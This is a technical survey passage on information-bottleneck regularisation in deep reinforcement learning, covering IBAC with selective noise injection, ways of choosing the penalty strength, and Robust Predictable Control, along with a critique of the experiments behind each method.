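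The best penalty strength may leave much more information in the representation than the task needs. Alemi and colleagues got their best results when the average KL divergence was on the order of 10 to 100 bits, although identifying a digit takes only 3.3. The divergence is an upper bound on the information in the codes, so they may have held less, but the penalty evidently doesn't need to bring that information close to the minimum to regularise well.

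### Turning the policy gradient into a bottleneck

Igl and colleagues adapted the VIB to an actor-critic algorithm and called the result Information Bottleneck Actor Critic (IBAC). Its critic is a network that estimates V(s), the expected future reward from state s. A classifier learns by increasing the average of ln p(y|x), where y is the correct label for x.

A policy-gradient algorithm instead increases the average of

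A(s,a) ln π(a|s)

where A(s,a) is the advantage of the action, and the algorithm holds the data and the advantages fixed while it computes the gradient. The similarity is what allows the agent's own actions to serve as labels. If a jump has an advantage of 2, the algorithm makes jumping there more likely and gives the example a weight of 2. If the advantage is −2, the algorithm makes jumping less likely, with the same weight.

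To make the comparison formal, Igl and colleagues define a joint distribution over states and actions, proportional to how often the state comes up, times the probability of the action, times its advantage. They then follow Alemi's derivation, asking Z to keep information about actions drawn from this distribution and to lose information about the state. The result is to maximise the average of

A(s,a) ln π(a|z) − β KL(p(z|s)‖r(z)), with z = μ(s) + σ(s)ε

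This argument is looser than the one for classifiers. Advantages can be negative, and by definition they average to zero over the policy's actions in each state, so they can't be the weights of a probability distribution, and the first term measures information about good actions only by analogy. The objective still works in practice, because its gradient is a policy gradient for the noisy network plus the gradient of the penalty.

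IBAC also keeps two standard parts of actor-critic training, the critic's prediction error and an entropy bonus. Because the critic reads Z too, the code has to keep whatever helps predict future reward, even if it makes no difference to the next action. Igl and colleagues apply the entropy bonus to π(a|z), the policy's distribution over actions once z is known, rather than to π(a|s). Noise in z could supply some of the randomness in π(a|s), and they planned to switch that noise off when the agent plays.

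### Where noise does harm

Igl and colleagues identify three ways in which the noise in a code interferes with an agent's training.

One is bad rollouts. A rollout is a stretch of play the agent learns from, and a mistimed jump can cut it short.

Noise also disturbs the importance weights. PPO, the algorithm they used, collects a batch of data and then makes several updates with it. To correct for changes in the policy since the data was collected, it weights each action by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. Before the first update, the ratio should be 1. But suppose the draw of z during play gave jumping a probability of 0.8, and a new draw during the first update gives it 0.4. The ratio is then 0.5 even though the policy has not changed, and PPO may clip the contribution of that jump as if the policy had already moved too far.

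The third problem is a noisy critic. In its simplest form, the estimated advantage is

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In CoinRun the reward r is zero until the agent reaches the coin, so at almost every step the advantage is the difference between two of the critic's estimates. Noise in either estimate directly adds noise to the policy's update.

Selective Noise Injection (SNI) is their remedy. The algorithm can switch off the noise in a VIB by passing on the mean, μ, instead of a random draw. With SNI, it does this whenever the agent plays and whenever the critic makes an estimate. For the policy update, it mixes two gradients computed from the same data:

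λ × (gradient with noise off) + (1 − λ) × (gradient with noise on)

At λ = 0.5 the two have equal weight. The policy outputs probabilities, so the agent's behaviour is still random, but the code no longer adds to the randomness.

SNI completely removes the code's noise from the rollouts and the critic, but only reduces it in the importance weights, because half of the update still compares a noisy policy with the noise-free one that collected the data. Igl and colleagues roughly measured the remaining variation by tracking the KL divergence between the policy that collected the data and the one being updated. The divergence was lower for the noise-free half of the update than for the noisy half. In the noisy half, it was much higher with dropout (a common regulariser that randomly zeroes some of the network's activations) than with IBAC.

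The bound on I(S;A) applies to a policy that samples z. With the noise switched off, the agent acts on μ and can respond to differences between means that are far smaller than σ. Training on the noisy half discourages the agent from relying on such differences but doesn't prevent it.

At λ = 1 the noise never reaches the policy at all. The standard deviation then has no effect on reward, so the penalty drives it to 1, and the formula for the KL divergence reduces to

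½ Σ μ²

This is an L2 penalty on activations, meaning that it penalises the squared size of the numbers in the code. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) shows the connection by splitting the divergence into the average squared size of the code minus the entropy of the noise. If the noise is fixed, only the squared size can change.

An L2 penalty doesn't limit information. The encoder could divide every mean by 1,000 and the next layer could multiply by 1,000, which would cut the penalty by a factor of a million without losing any detail. Comparing λ = 0.5 with λ = 1 is therefore a useful check on whether the noise contributes anything beyond keeping activations small. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues run the λ = 1 version directly as an L2 penalty in *IBAC SNI*, the code for their experiments.

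### A choice between two features

Igl and colleagues first tested the VIB on an artificial classification task with no agent. Each example was a string of 100 numbers that belonged to one of five classes and contained two clues to its class. One was a noisy curve running through the whole string. The other was a pattern of 20 numbers that replaced part of the string at one of three positions. Only the pattern carried over to the test set, so a network that had learned to recognise the curves would fail there. Since every network fitted the training data perfectly, each network's test loss showed which clue it had relied on.

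The researchers varied how general the long curves were, using from 2 to 64 per class. With fewer curves, each appeared in more training examples, which made the curves more useful to learn relative to the short pattern. They also varied the number of training examples from 64 to 2,048. Weight decay (an L2 penalty on the network's weights), dropout and no regularisation performed about equally well. The VIB relied more on the short pattern, both with few examples and when the two clues were nearly equally general. This result held across a range of penalty strengths.

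Of their three experiments, this one comes closest to testing an agent out of distribution, because a clue that worked in training stops working. But the penalty itself doesn't explain the result, because a code that holds only the class needs at most 2.3 bits and is penalised equally whichever clue the encoder gets the class from. The preference probably arises during learning, when a feature that recurs in many examples gives a more consistent signal through the noise. If so, the same effect wouldn't keep the VIB from learning a shortcut that works in every training example, such as running right in CoinRun when the coin is always at the end.

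### Rooms in a new layout every time

In the second experiment's task, Multiroom, the agent had to get through one, two or three connected rooms to a goal as quickly as possible. It saw the whole 11×11 grid and could turn, move forward, and open or close doors. Each episode had a new random layout, so the agent hardly ever saw the same situation twice.

Igl and colleagues trained each agent for 100 million frames and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. IBAC with SNI solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. The agents without a bottleneck, which used weight decay, dropout or no regularisation, solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. SNI made IBAC slightly worse in single rooms but better in the more complex layouts.

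Training and evaluation both drew from the full range of layouts, so there was no separate test set. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent can learn a task in which memorising is useless, not the size of a generalisation gap. The difference is large, and 30 seeds is a reasonable number, but the other agents may have failed for reasons besides overfitting. A goal three rooms away is hard to find by chance, and an agent that rarely reaches it has little to learn from.

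It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from compression. The best β was 0.000001, the smallest of the four values Igl and colleagues tried. With that weight, an information term of 100 nats adds only 0.0001 to the training loss. They report how well the agents did but not how much information the agents' codes held, so the experiment doesn't establish that the successful agents used less information than the others.

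The evidence for SNI on this task was weaker at first. In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, one reviewer pointed out that IBAC with SNI had the highest variance of all the methods, although it was meant to reduce variance. The reviewer also thought that IBAC without SNI was still improving and would very likely overtake the version with SNI if trained longer. Another reviewer objected that five seeds were too few. The final version used 30, but training still stopped at 100 million frames.

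### CoinRun with regularisation in every arm

The third experiment did have a separate test set. Igl and colleagues trained agents on the same 500 CoinRun levels as Cobbe and colleagues and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. Every agent in the main comparison used weight decay and data augmentation that covered random rectangles of the image with random colours. The baseline used only these two methods, while other agents added dropout, IBAC or batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the current batch of data. They ran each method with three random seeds.

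IBAC with SNI at λ = 0.5 clearly beat the baseline on new levels. It also beat the λ = 1 version, so the noise helped more than an L2 penalty on activations could. SNI significantly improved IBAC, probably because a single bad move in CoinRun can end the episode. Dropout and batch normalisation both made the baseline worse, even though the best agent in Cobbe's study combined batch normalisation with weight decay and augmentation.

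The coin is worth 10 points, as *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, so dividing the average return by 10 gives the share of levels solved. Igl (2020), in *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, charts the same results, with ranges of 6 to 8 for test returns and 1.75 to 3.5 for the generalisation gap. The agents therefore solved roughly 60% to 80% of the new levels, and even the best had a gap of at least about 17 percentage points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 80.3% that Cobbe's deeper network achieved, because the test levels were harder, which may also account for some of the gap.

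Three seeds per method is a small sample, but *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), which built on the same code, also found IBAC with SNI stronger than weight decay and augmentation alone.

The new levels came from the same game and had the coin in its usual place, so they mainly test ordinary overfitting and only weakly test OOD performance. Igl and colleagues were interested in whether an agent can extract better features from images, which they distinguish from coping with hidden changes in physics such as friction. They concede that compression may not help under a shifted distribution, and this caveat applies to both problems. They did not run the test in which the coin moves on any of their agents.

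In an appendix experiment, Igl and colleagues removed weight decay and data augmentation. IBAC still learned faster, but its performance on new levels declined as training continued, so the information penalty alone did not prevent overfitting. They suggest that IBAC finds more general features early on, then overfits unless something else prevents it. This would explain why it combines well with weight decay. The same pattern would be expected if the encoder gradually memorised the training levels while its code stayed compact.

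Their case for IBAC rests largely on the early part of training, when the agent has seen few states. An image-classifier experiment in Igl's thesis gives evidence that starting with little data can do lasting damage. One network trained on the full dataset for 2,500 passes. Another started with a small fraction of the images, received more after each pass until it had all of them after 1,000 passes, and then trained on the full set for another 1,500. Both ended up with almost no errors on the training images, 0.17% and 0.18%, but on test images the first had an error rate of 14.8% and the second 23.4%.

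If the same thing happens to agents, compressing features early could help even if the penalty's effect later wears off. But the bottleneck doesn't seem to prevent all of the damage. Igl's method periodically trains a fresh network to imitate the current agent, then continues with the new network. This raised average test performance across six procedurally generated games, both for ordinary PPO and for agents that already used IBAC with SNI.

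## Choosing the strength of the penalty

Igl and colleagues tried the same four values of the penalty strength, β, in both of their games. The best value was 0.000001 in Multiroom and 0.0001 in CoinRun, a hundredfold difference. Researchers therefore have to find β by experiment. A bad choice can stop the agent from learning, and using the test results to choose β makes those results less convincing.

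### Too weak and too strong

If β is too small, the penalty has little effect. The encoder still adds noise to the code, but it can spread the means so far apart that the noise doesn't obscure the differences between them. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, saw this when they trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the character's movements from the recorded ones, and the character earns reward for fooling it. The bottleneck is on the discriminator, not on the policy. For a backflip, the average error in joint angles was 0.67 radians when the researchers only added noise to the discriminator's last hidden layer, and 0.36 when they also limited the information in that layer.

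If β is too large, the code collapses and the policy has to ignore its input. A CoinRun agent then chooses each action with a fixed probability, whatever is on the screen. This is easy to notice because the training score drops. A penalty that is too weak is harder to spot because the training score looks fine.

### Why a strong penalty is worst at the start

An encoder and a policy that start from scratch depend on each other, and a small example shows what a penalty does to them. Suppose there are two equally likely states, x = 1 and x = −1, and the agent should jump in one and run in the other. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The encoder outputs a code z with mean wx and standard deviation 1, and the policy jumps with probability 1/(1 + e^(−vz)). While the weights w and v are small, the objective is approximately

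½ + vw/4 − ½βw²

The reward term contains the product of the two weights. Raising w helps only if the policy already reads the code, and raising v helps only if the code already carries something. Under gradient ascent the two weights grow in proportion to e^(gt), where t is training time and

g = ½ [√(β² + ¼) − β]

Without a penalty, g is 0.25. It falls to 0.059 at β = 1 and 0.012 at β = 5. At β = 5, the agent therefore takes about 20 times as long to start using the state as it does without a penalty, even though using the state would still improve the objective.

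The slowdown is much worse when rewards are rare, as they tend to be for a beginner in a hard game. If only one state in ten offers any reward, the reward term is a tenth as large, and a penalty of β = 1 slows growth by a factor of 40 instead of 4.

### Raising β gradually

Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. They address it by annealing, starting with a deterministic encoder and no penalty, then slowly raising β. By the time the penalty is strong, the encoder already extracts useful information and only has to discard the rest. They report that agents trained this way could learn with much larger values of β than agents trained with those values from the start.

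Their objective is the average return minus the usual KL penalty on the code. The penalty affects training in two ways. It changes the encoder directly, and it should also change the reward, because the agent's actions determine which states it has to encode. The paper prints this modified reward as

r′ = r + β KL(p(z|s)‖r(z))

The plus sign is inconsistent with the objective, which subtracts the divergence. As written, the formula would reward the agent for entering states that need more information. The sign may be a misprint, but anyone who implements the method from the formula would give the agent the wrong incentive.

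The maze experiment measured how fast agents learn. In each trial, the researchers drew four random mazes, trained a policy on three of them, and then kept training it on the fourth. With a tight bottleneck (β = 0.05), the agent reached a near-optimal average reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as an agent with an ordinary encoder. With a loose bottleneck (β = 0.0001), it was no faster than the ordinary agent. This isn't a zero-shot result, because all the agents trained on the fourth maze.

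The other three experiments were zero-shot tests with altered physics. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. HalfCheetah and Humanoid are simulated robots that have to move forward.

| Environment | What changed | Training range | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push force | 7–13 | 1–40, then 80 and 160 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.45–0.55 | 0.1–1.7, then 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8 |
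| HalfCheetah | Torso density | 750–1,000 | 50–2,000 |
| Humanoid | Mass and joint damping, as multiples of normal | 0.8–1.25 | 0.5–1.55 |

CartPole gave the most striking result. The ordinary agent did well in training but failed at unseen pole lengths. The agent with the bottleneck coped with almost every combination in the main test range and scored above 195 out of 200 in all six combinations of the extreme values.

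Those six settings are less extreme than they look. A push turns the pole at a rate roughly proportional to force divided by length, and in training that ratio was between about 13 and 29. In three of the six settings, the strong push and the long pole largely cancel out, so the ratio is 23.5 in two of them and 11.8 in the third. The main test range is better evidence because the ordinary agent failed there on the same grid.

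Lu and colleagues say that the bottleneck forced the network to learn a general representation of the dynamics that it could adapt to new values, but the bottleneck more likely led to a single way of balancing that happens to work for many poles. The agent observes only the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed of the pole's tip. It can't see the pole's length or the strength of its own push, and its network has no memory from which to infer them.

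The robot results are weaker. In HalfCheetah, both agents got worse outside the training range. The agent with the bottleneck did better in most test settings, especially when the torso was lighter than in training, but the ordinary agent did better in some. In Humanoid, the best value of β gave an average reward about 30% higher than the ordinary agent's in unseen settings.

The CartPole and HalfCheetah results are averages over 20 episodes, and the paper doesn't give the number of random seeds for any of the three environments. Twenty episodes show how much one trained policy's performance varies between episodes, but not whether a second training run would produce an equally good policy. Differences between training runs are often large in reinforcement learning.

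### The rise and the cliff

Lu and colleagues also tested the CartPole agent at many points along the annealing schedule and counted the unseen settings, out of 20, in which it scored above 150. The count rose as β went from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, then fell sharply. Because the improvement extends over a hundredfold range of β, a single lucky value of β is an unlikely explanation.

However, β and training time increased together. The policy at 10⁻⁵ had trained for longer than the policy at 10⁻⁷, so some of the rise could be due to the extra training. Separating the two effects would require a run of the same length with β held at zero, tested at the same points.

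The values of β are surprisingly small. At β = 10⁻⁵, a code that uses 100 nats incurs a penalty of 0.001 per step, while the agent earns a reward of 1 per step. Such small values may be enough because the agent had already mastered the training settings. When nearly every episode earns the full 200 points, no action has much of an advantage over another, and the reward gradient almost vanishes. Even a tiny penalty can then compress the code until the agent starts dropping the pole.

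### An agent that couldn't adapt to a rising penalty

Annealing failed in a navigation task in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (Grande, Batra and Wijmans, 2021). A simulated robot has to stop within 0.36 metres of given coordinates in a building it has never seen. During training, the robot receives its exact position and heading through a noisy code with a KL penalty. At test time, the robot no longer gets these readings, and the code is random noise.

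A fixed β of 10 worked well. At β = 1 the robot came to depend on the location readings and did badly without them. When the researchers started with a low β and raised it, the policy couldn't adapt, and the robot had to learn almost from scratch once the penalty reached its final strength.

The results are compatible because the two bottlenecks serve different purposes. The CartPole agent still sees the state at test time, so it can start with all the detail and discard what it doesn't need. Grande's robot loses the penalised information completely, so an early phase with a weak penalty teaches it to navigate by readings it won't have at test time. Grande and colleagues think a better schedule could still outperform a fixed β.

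They also found that the information in the code declined during training as the robot learned to track its own position, even though β stayed at 10. A constant β therefore doesn't keep the amount of information constant.

### Setting a budget instead of a price

A researcher can instead fix the amount of information and let an algorithm find β. The problem is then to maximise the average return subject to

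average over s of KL(p(z|s)‖r(z)) ≤ C

where C is the budget. The usual method is dual gradient descent, which alternates between two steps. The algorithm first updates the networks with the current β, then compares the information used with the budget and adjusts β:

β ← max(0, β + η (KL − C))

Here KL is the average divergence in the current batch and η is a small step size. β rises when the code exceeds the budget and falls, possibly to zero, when the code stays under it.

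Peng and colleagues used this rule with a step size η of 0.00001 and a budget C of 0.5. They chose this budget because they reasoned that a discriminator with less than 1 bit of information can't tell two classes apart perfectly. If the code were at 2.5, which is 2 over the budget, each update would raise β by 0.00002.

They also compared the rule with fixed values of β on a task in which the character learns to run by watching a video. When β was too small, the result was the same as with no bottleneck. Large values sped up early learning but worsened final performance. The adaptive rule did best overall. This is the most direct comparison of a fixed penalty with a budget among these experiments, but it concerns a discriminator, and a policy's information needs may change differently during training.

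Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, whose method also predicts future codes, apply a budget to a policy and update the logarithm of β:

log β ← log β − η (C − KL)

Updating log β keeps β positive and changes it by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. They start at β = 10⁻⁶, so the agent first learns with almost no penalty, and β then rises while the code is over budget. A budget can therefore produce an annealing schedule automatically. Their optimiser changes log β by at most roughly 0.0003 per update, so raising β from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 takes at least about 30,000 updates.

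| Method | What the researcher sets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | One price for the whole of training | A price that suits a trained agent may stop a beginner from learning |
| Annealed β | A starting value, a speed and a stopping point | The policy may come to rely on information it later loses |
| Budget | An amount of information, C | The right amount is unknown, and β may react too slowly or too fast |

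An information budget is easier to interpret than a penalty coefficient, but someone still has to choose it. The budget limits information only indirectly, through the KL bound. Because it limits the average over states, an agent can use a lot of information in a few states if it uses little in the rest.

Fixed penalties remain common. In *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) penalise the links through which agents in a team exchange information. They describe a version with dual updates for separate groups of links, but by default they use the same fixed weight for every group. They penalise links within a group less than links between groups by giving the within-group links a prior with a larger variance.

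### Starting coarse

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, goes in the opposite direction from Lu and colleagues, starting with strong compression and relaxing it. The agent first solves a simplified version of the task, in which similar combinations of state and action are merged. Rosas proves that the error in the resulting values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

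Learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified task, and abstraction error bounds the performance lost by simplifying it. With γ = 0.9, a learning error of 0.2 and an abstraction error of 0.2, the combined bound is 4. More practice on the same version of the task can reduce the bound to 2 at best. Rosas's rule is to move to a finer version when the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error, as it has here.

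In three small grid-based tasks, the first of these policies to perform optimally kept 13% to 32% of the original number of state-action combinations, measured by the information in the code. Rosas compared these policies with two exact methods, which merge only what is equivalent for planning. One method kept 20% to 95% of the combinations, and the other kept all of them in every task.

A coarse start works here because the algorithm begins with a measure of how similar two state-action pairs are, based on their rewards and where they lead, so even its coarsest version of the task merges similar pairs. A neural encoder has no such measure at the start of training, and under a strong penalty the information it keeps may be useless. Rosas tested the method only on small tasks solvable with tables, and on the same tasks it had learned, so the results measure compression, not generalisation.

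### Why β means little outside its own experiment

The clearest reason is the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by a constant c gives

c E[return] − β I = c (E[return] − (β/c) I)

where I is the information used. The larger rewards have made the penalty c times weaker. To get the same policy as before, the researcher has to multiply β by c as well.

In the two-state example with a penalty on actions, when the right action earned a reward of 1 and β was 0.5, the best policy was right 88% of the time and used 0.47 bits. If the reward rises to 10 and β stays at 0.5, the best policy is right practically every time and uses almost the full bit. Raising β to 5 brings it back to 88%. With a limit of 0.47 bits, the algorithm would find β = 0.5 in the first case and β = 5 in the second, and the policies would be identical. Many implementations of PPO also divide the advantages by their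 standard deviation in each batch, so the effective strength of the penalty relative to the rewards can change during training even when the rewards and β don't.

The size of the penalty at a given β also depends on the number of dimensions in the code, because the KL divergence is summed over them. Lu's codes had between 32 and 128 dimensions. If each dimension contributes 0.005 nats, the total is 0.16 nats for 32 dimensions and 0.64 for 128. A program that averages over dimensions instead of summing makes the penalty on the 128-dimensional code 128 times weaker at the same β. The prior's standard deviation also affects the penalty. If the code has the same standard deviation as the prior, a mean 1 away from the prior's adds 0.5 nats when that standard deviation is 1 and 0.125 when it is 2.

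The strength of the penalty also depends on where the KL term is applied. Igl and colleagues put it only in the training loss, so each state's penalty affects only the encoder. If the term is also part of the reward, the agent accounts for all its future penalties. At γ = 0.99, a constant penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 1 over a long episode. A penalty on actions can measure at most ln|A| nats of information per step, but a code can hold far more.

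### Tuning on the test environments

Choosing β on the shifted environments undermines the test. The result can still show that a good value exists, but someone deploying an agent in an unfamiliar setting has to choose β before seeing how the agent performs there.

Choosing the β with the highest measured score also inflates that score. Suppose ten settings of β are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points too high on average. If the researcher compares it with the score of an ordinary agent tested only once, the penalty will appear to help even when it does nothing.

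The experiments differ a good deal in how they chose β.

| Experiment | β | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Igl and colleagues, Multiroom | 0.000001 | Best of four values; training and evaluation layouts came from the same distribution |
| Igl and colleagues, CoinRun | 0.0001 | Best of four values; no separate validation levels described |
| Lu and colleagues, CartPole | 0.00005 | Evaluations during annealing, including the shifted settings |
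| Lu and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 0.0005 | As for CartPole |
| Lu and colleagues, Humanoid | 0.008 | Comparison of values by reward on unseen settings |
| Grande and colleagues, navigation | 10 | Evaluations without the location readings; a public leaderboard had a separate test set |
| Malloy and colleagues, Ant | 0.2 | Performance on the unchanged robot |
| Malloy and colleagues, double pendulum | 2.0 | Performance on the unchanged robot |

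Lu and colleagues describe no separate validation set, so their physics results aren't blind tests of out-of-distribution performance. Their penalty settings are also hard to reproduce because the published values conflict. For the maze, the penalty β is 0.05 in the text but 0.005 in the list of settings. The best CartPole policy used a β of 0.00005, but according to the text, robustness stops rising and begins to fall sharply at 0.00001. If the best setting really is that close to the sharp fall, a small error in β could remove most of the agent's robustness.

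Malloy's robot experiments had the cleanest test, but tuning β on the unchanged environment won't always find the best value. Agents trained with a wide range of β may perform equally well in training and differ only when the environment changes, as the CartPole agents seem to have done. A researcher could choose β using one kind of change, such as pole length, and reserve another, such as push force, for the final test.

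The size of the change should also be set in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues used much larger changes in mass and friction than earlier work because they found that ordinary agents coped with the smaller ones. This makes the comparison more informative, but it also selects for conditions in which the ordinary agent fails.

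## Compressing behaviour over time with a predictive model

A CoinRun agent running along flat ground sees almost the same picture at every step. When it jumps, the character's path through the air follows from its speed at take-off. The agent could have predicted most of this, so each new observation adds little information. An ordinary VIB still applies the full penalty at every step, because it compares each code with the same fixed distribution.

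Suppose one dimension of the code has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Its KL divergence from a standard normal distribution is ½ (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or 2.32 nats. Now suppose that a model, using only the previous code and action, had predicted a mean of 1.9 with the same standard deviation. When two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

(difference between the means)² / 2σ²

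which here is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 nats. Over 100 steps like this, the fixed distribution leads to a total charge of 232 nats. With predictions the total is about 4.3 nats, and more than half of that is for the first step, when the agent has nothing to predict from.

### Robust Predictable Control

Eysenbach and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, Robust Predictable Control (RPC). It has an encoder, p(z|s), and a policy, π(a|z), like the VIB agents described earlier. It also has a latent model, m(z′|z,a), which predicts the next code, z′, from the current code and action. The latent model doesn't try to predict the next image. Its prediction replaces the fixed distribution r(z) as the prior, and the reward becomes

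r̃ = r(s,a) + β [ln m(z′|z,a) − ln p(z′|s′)]

The bracket, averaged over random draws of z′, equals −KL(p(z′|s′)‖m(z′|z,a)). The agent therefore loses reward in proportion to the information in the new code beyond what the latent model predicted. At β = 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward for the example step by 0.002 instead of 0.232. The prior for the first code of an episode is a standard normal distribution.

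The sum of these penalties is an upper bound on the information that flows from the states into the codes, which is what the penalty is meant to limit. Eysenbach and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the mutual information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of codes. That isn't quite right, because an agent's codes also influence its later states. If the agent makes a random choice inside its code and turns left or right accordingly, its later positions reveal the code, but it incurs no penalty.

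A critic learns to estimate the future total of r̃, including future penalties. It can take the full state as input, because only the policy has to be compressed. The encoder, latent model and policy share one objective, the critic's estimate minus the current penalty. Training on it makes the latent model better at predicting codes and the codes easier to predict. The researcher sets an information budget, and dual gradient descent adjusts β to meet it.

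For a given critic and latent model, the best encoder has a familiar form:

p(z|s) ∝ m(z|previous z, previous a) exp(Q(s,z)/β)

where Q(s,z) is the expected future return if the policy acts on code z in state s. As with a penalty on actions, the solution starts from the prior, which here is the prediction, and the encoder departs from it only where the observation is worth the price.

However, a detail can be predictable without being relevant. For example, the artwork in a CoinRun level stays much the same throughout. If the code holds the 9 bits that identify one of 500 training levels, an ordinary VIB penalises those bits at every step, for a total of 900 bits over 100 steps. With a predicted prior, the penalty is about 9 bits on the first frame and almost nothing afterwards. At the same β, RPC therefore does much less than an ordinary bottleneck to discourage an agent from recognising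 its training levels. It mainly penalises details that change unpredictably. None of the RPC experiments used separate sets of generated levels for training and testing, so they don't show how much this matters.

### Fewer overtakes and longer steps

Since the penalty is part of the reward, the agent can also reduce it by choosing where to go. Suppose that following the car ahead earns 1 point per step and uses 0.02 nats, while overtaking earns 1.2 points and uses 0.5 nats. Overtaking gives a higher net reward only if β is below 0.2/0.48, or about 0.42. Above that, the agent does better by staying behind, even if it can overtake well.

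Eysenbach and colleagues saw this happen in a driving simulator that rewards the agent for going as fast as possible without crashing. On a two-way road, where the agent could overtake by moving into the oncoming lane, policies with smaller information budgets passed fewer cars. When the agent had to stay in its lane, the compressed policy stayed farther behind the car in front. It used more information whenever another car was within 15 metres, and it mostly avoided this by staying more than 30 metres back.

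The same thing happened to a simulated walking robot. It needed much more information each time a foot touched the ground, so the compressed policy took bigger steps and touched the ground less often.

The agents appear cautious in the driving tasks because careful driving happens to need less information there than reckless driving. The penalty is for information and takes no account of danger, so an agent can also reduce it by not looking at other cars. On the two-way road, the agents often crashed at first, so the researchers had to add a 50-point penalty for crashing.

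### More reward from the same budget

The main experiment compared RPC with other bottlenecks at equal information budgets. One was Igl's ordinary VIB, and another was Lu's version with the information cost in the reward. The third was a VIB with a recurrent network, which has a memory and could in theory learn to do everything RPC does. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with a budget of 0.3 bits per observation, the average returns were as follows:

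| Method | Return on Walker at 0.3 bits per observation |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| VIB with a recurrent network | 1,978 |
| The other two VIBs | About 530 |

RPC also did better on almost all the other tasks, including two where the agent saw only images. Each result comes from five random seeds. RPC trained about 25% faster than the recurrent version because it learns from single steps instead of long sequences.

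Part of the difference comes from how information is measured. All the budgets apply to the KL bound, which is much looser with a fixed prior than with a predicted one. An ordinary VIB agent with a budget of 0.3 bits has to discard a lot of information that RPC can keep using almost none of its budget. The experiment shows that RPC makes better use of a given budget. It did not test generalisation, because every robot performed the task it had trained on.

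The codes became sparser as the bit budget shrank. On HalfCheetah, an uncompressed policy used all 50 dimensions of the code, while one with a budget of 10 bits used ten and one with 0.3 bits used two. At 10 bits, the agent also used more information from observations that were worth more in future reward. This is some evidence that RPC selects information by its value rather than just adding noise everywhere.

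### Lost observations, attacks and heavier robots

The remaining experiments changed something after training.

| Test | Out of distribution? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly missing observations | Yes, the sensor changed | Ordinary policies with a learned model, and the recurrent VIB |
| Adversarial nudges to the robot's state | Yes | An uncompressed policy |
| Adversarial changes to observations | Yes | Policies with different budgets |
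| Higher mass or lower friction | Yes | An uncompressed policy, and RPC with different budgets |
| New tasks for a robot arm | Yes, but with further learning | SAC from scratch, a constant action, and an untrained copy of RPC |

When an observation is missing, the RPC agent acts on the code that its latent model predicted. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped observations at random on HalfCheetah and Walker, and gave the ordinary policies used for comparison learned models to fill in the missing observations. With no observations missing, all the methods did about equally well. As more went missing, RPC kept a higher return than the others, although none of the agents had trained with missing observations. This is the most informative of the five tests, because the other agents could also predict what they couldn't see.

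The attacks were on the Ant robot. In one, an optimisation algorithm searched for the small change to the robot's state that would hurt the policy most. The compressed policy withstood larger changes than the uncompressed one, on average over 20 starting states. In the other attack, the attacker altered the agent's observations at every step, and policies with smaller budgets got higher returns. Agents that used 3 bits or more ended up on their backs, while those that used less stayed upright.

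Compressing the policy also made Ant more robust to extra mass and slippery ground. Comparing budgets of 0.3 and 3 bits showed a trade-off between performance under normal conditions and robustness to changed ones.

These are real out-of-distribution gains, but the tests that use attacks or vary mass and friction don't include an ordinary VIB for comparison. They therefore can't show that the predictive model was responsible, because the gains might come from compression of any kind. The experiments also leave out methods designed specifically for robustness, and Eysenbach and colleagues don't claim that compression is the best way to achieve it.

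For the reuse test, RPC first learned to push an object to varying places with a robot arm, using a code of only three dimensions. The networks were then frozen, and the arm was given new tasks, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or pushing an object around a wall. A search algorithm looked for one or two codes that would solve each task. The latent model supplied the codes that followed each one, so a single code stood for a sequence of 75 or 100 actions. This was much faster than learning each task from scratch with SAC, although SAC eventually did better on the wall task. The search needs many attempts at each new task, so this is not a zero-shot result.

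### How well the agent can act blind

If the latent model predicts the codes well, the agent should be able to act for a while without observing anything, which is called open-loop control. Eysenbach and colleagues prove two results about open-loop control and a lemma about generalisation.

They compare the normal agent, which gets each code from the encoder, with a blind one, which gets each code from the latent model. Everything else is the same for both, including the policy and the environment's response to each action. In the KL divergence between their two distributions over whole episodes, those shared parts cancel, and only the differences between encoder and model remain. The divergence is therefore the total information charge, which is at most the budget for the episode, C. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how much an average can differ between two distributions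 with a given KL divergence. If returns lie between 0 and Rmax, it gives

return when blind ≥ normal return − Rmax √(C/2)

with C in nats. At C = 0.02, acting blind costs at most a tenth of Rmax. At C = 2 the square root reaches 1, and the formula says only that the agent can't lose more than the maximum return, which is true of any agent.

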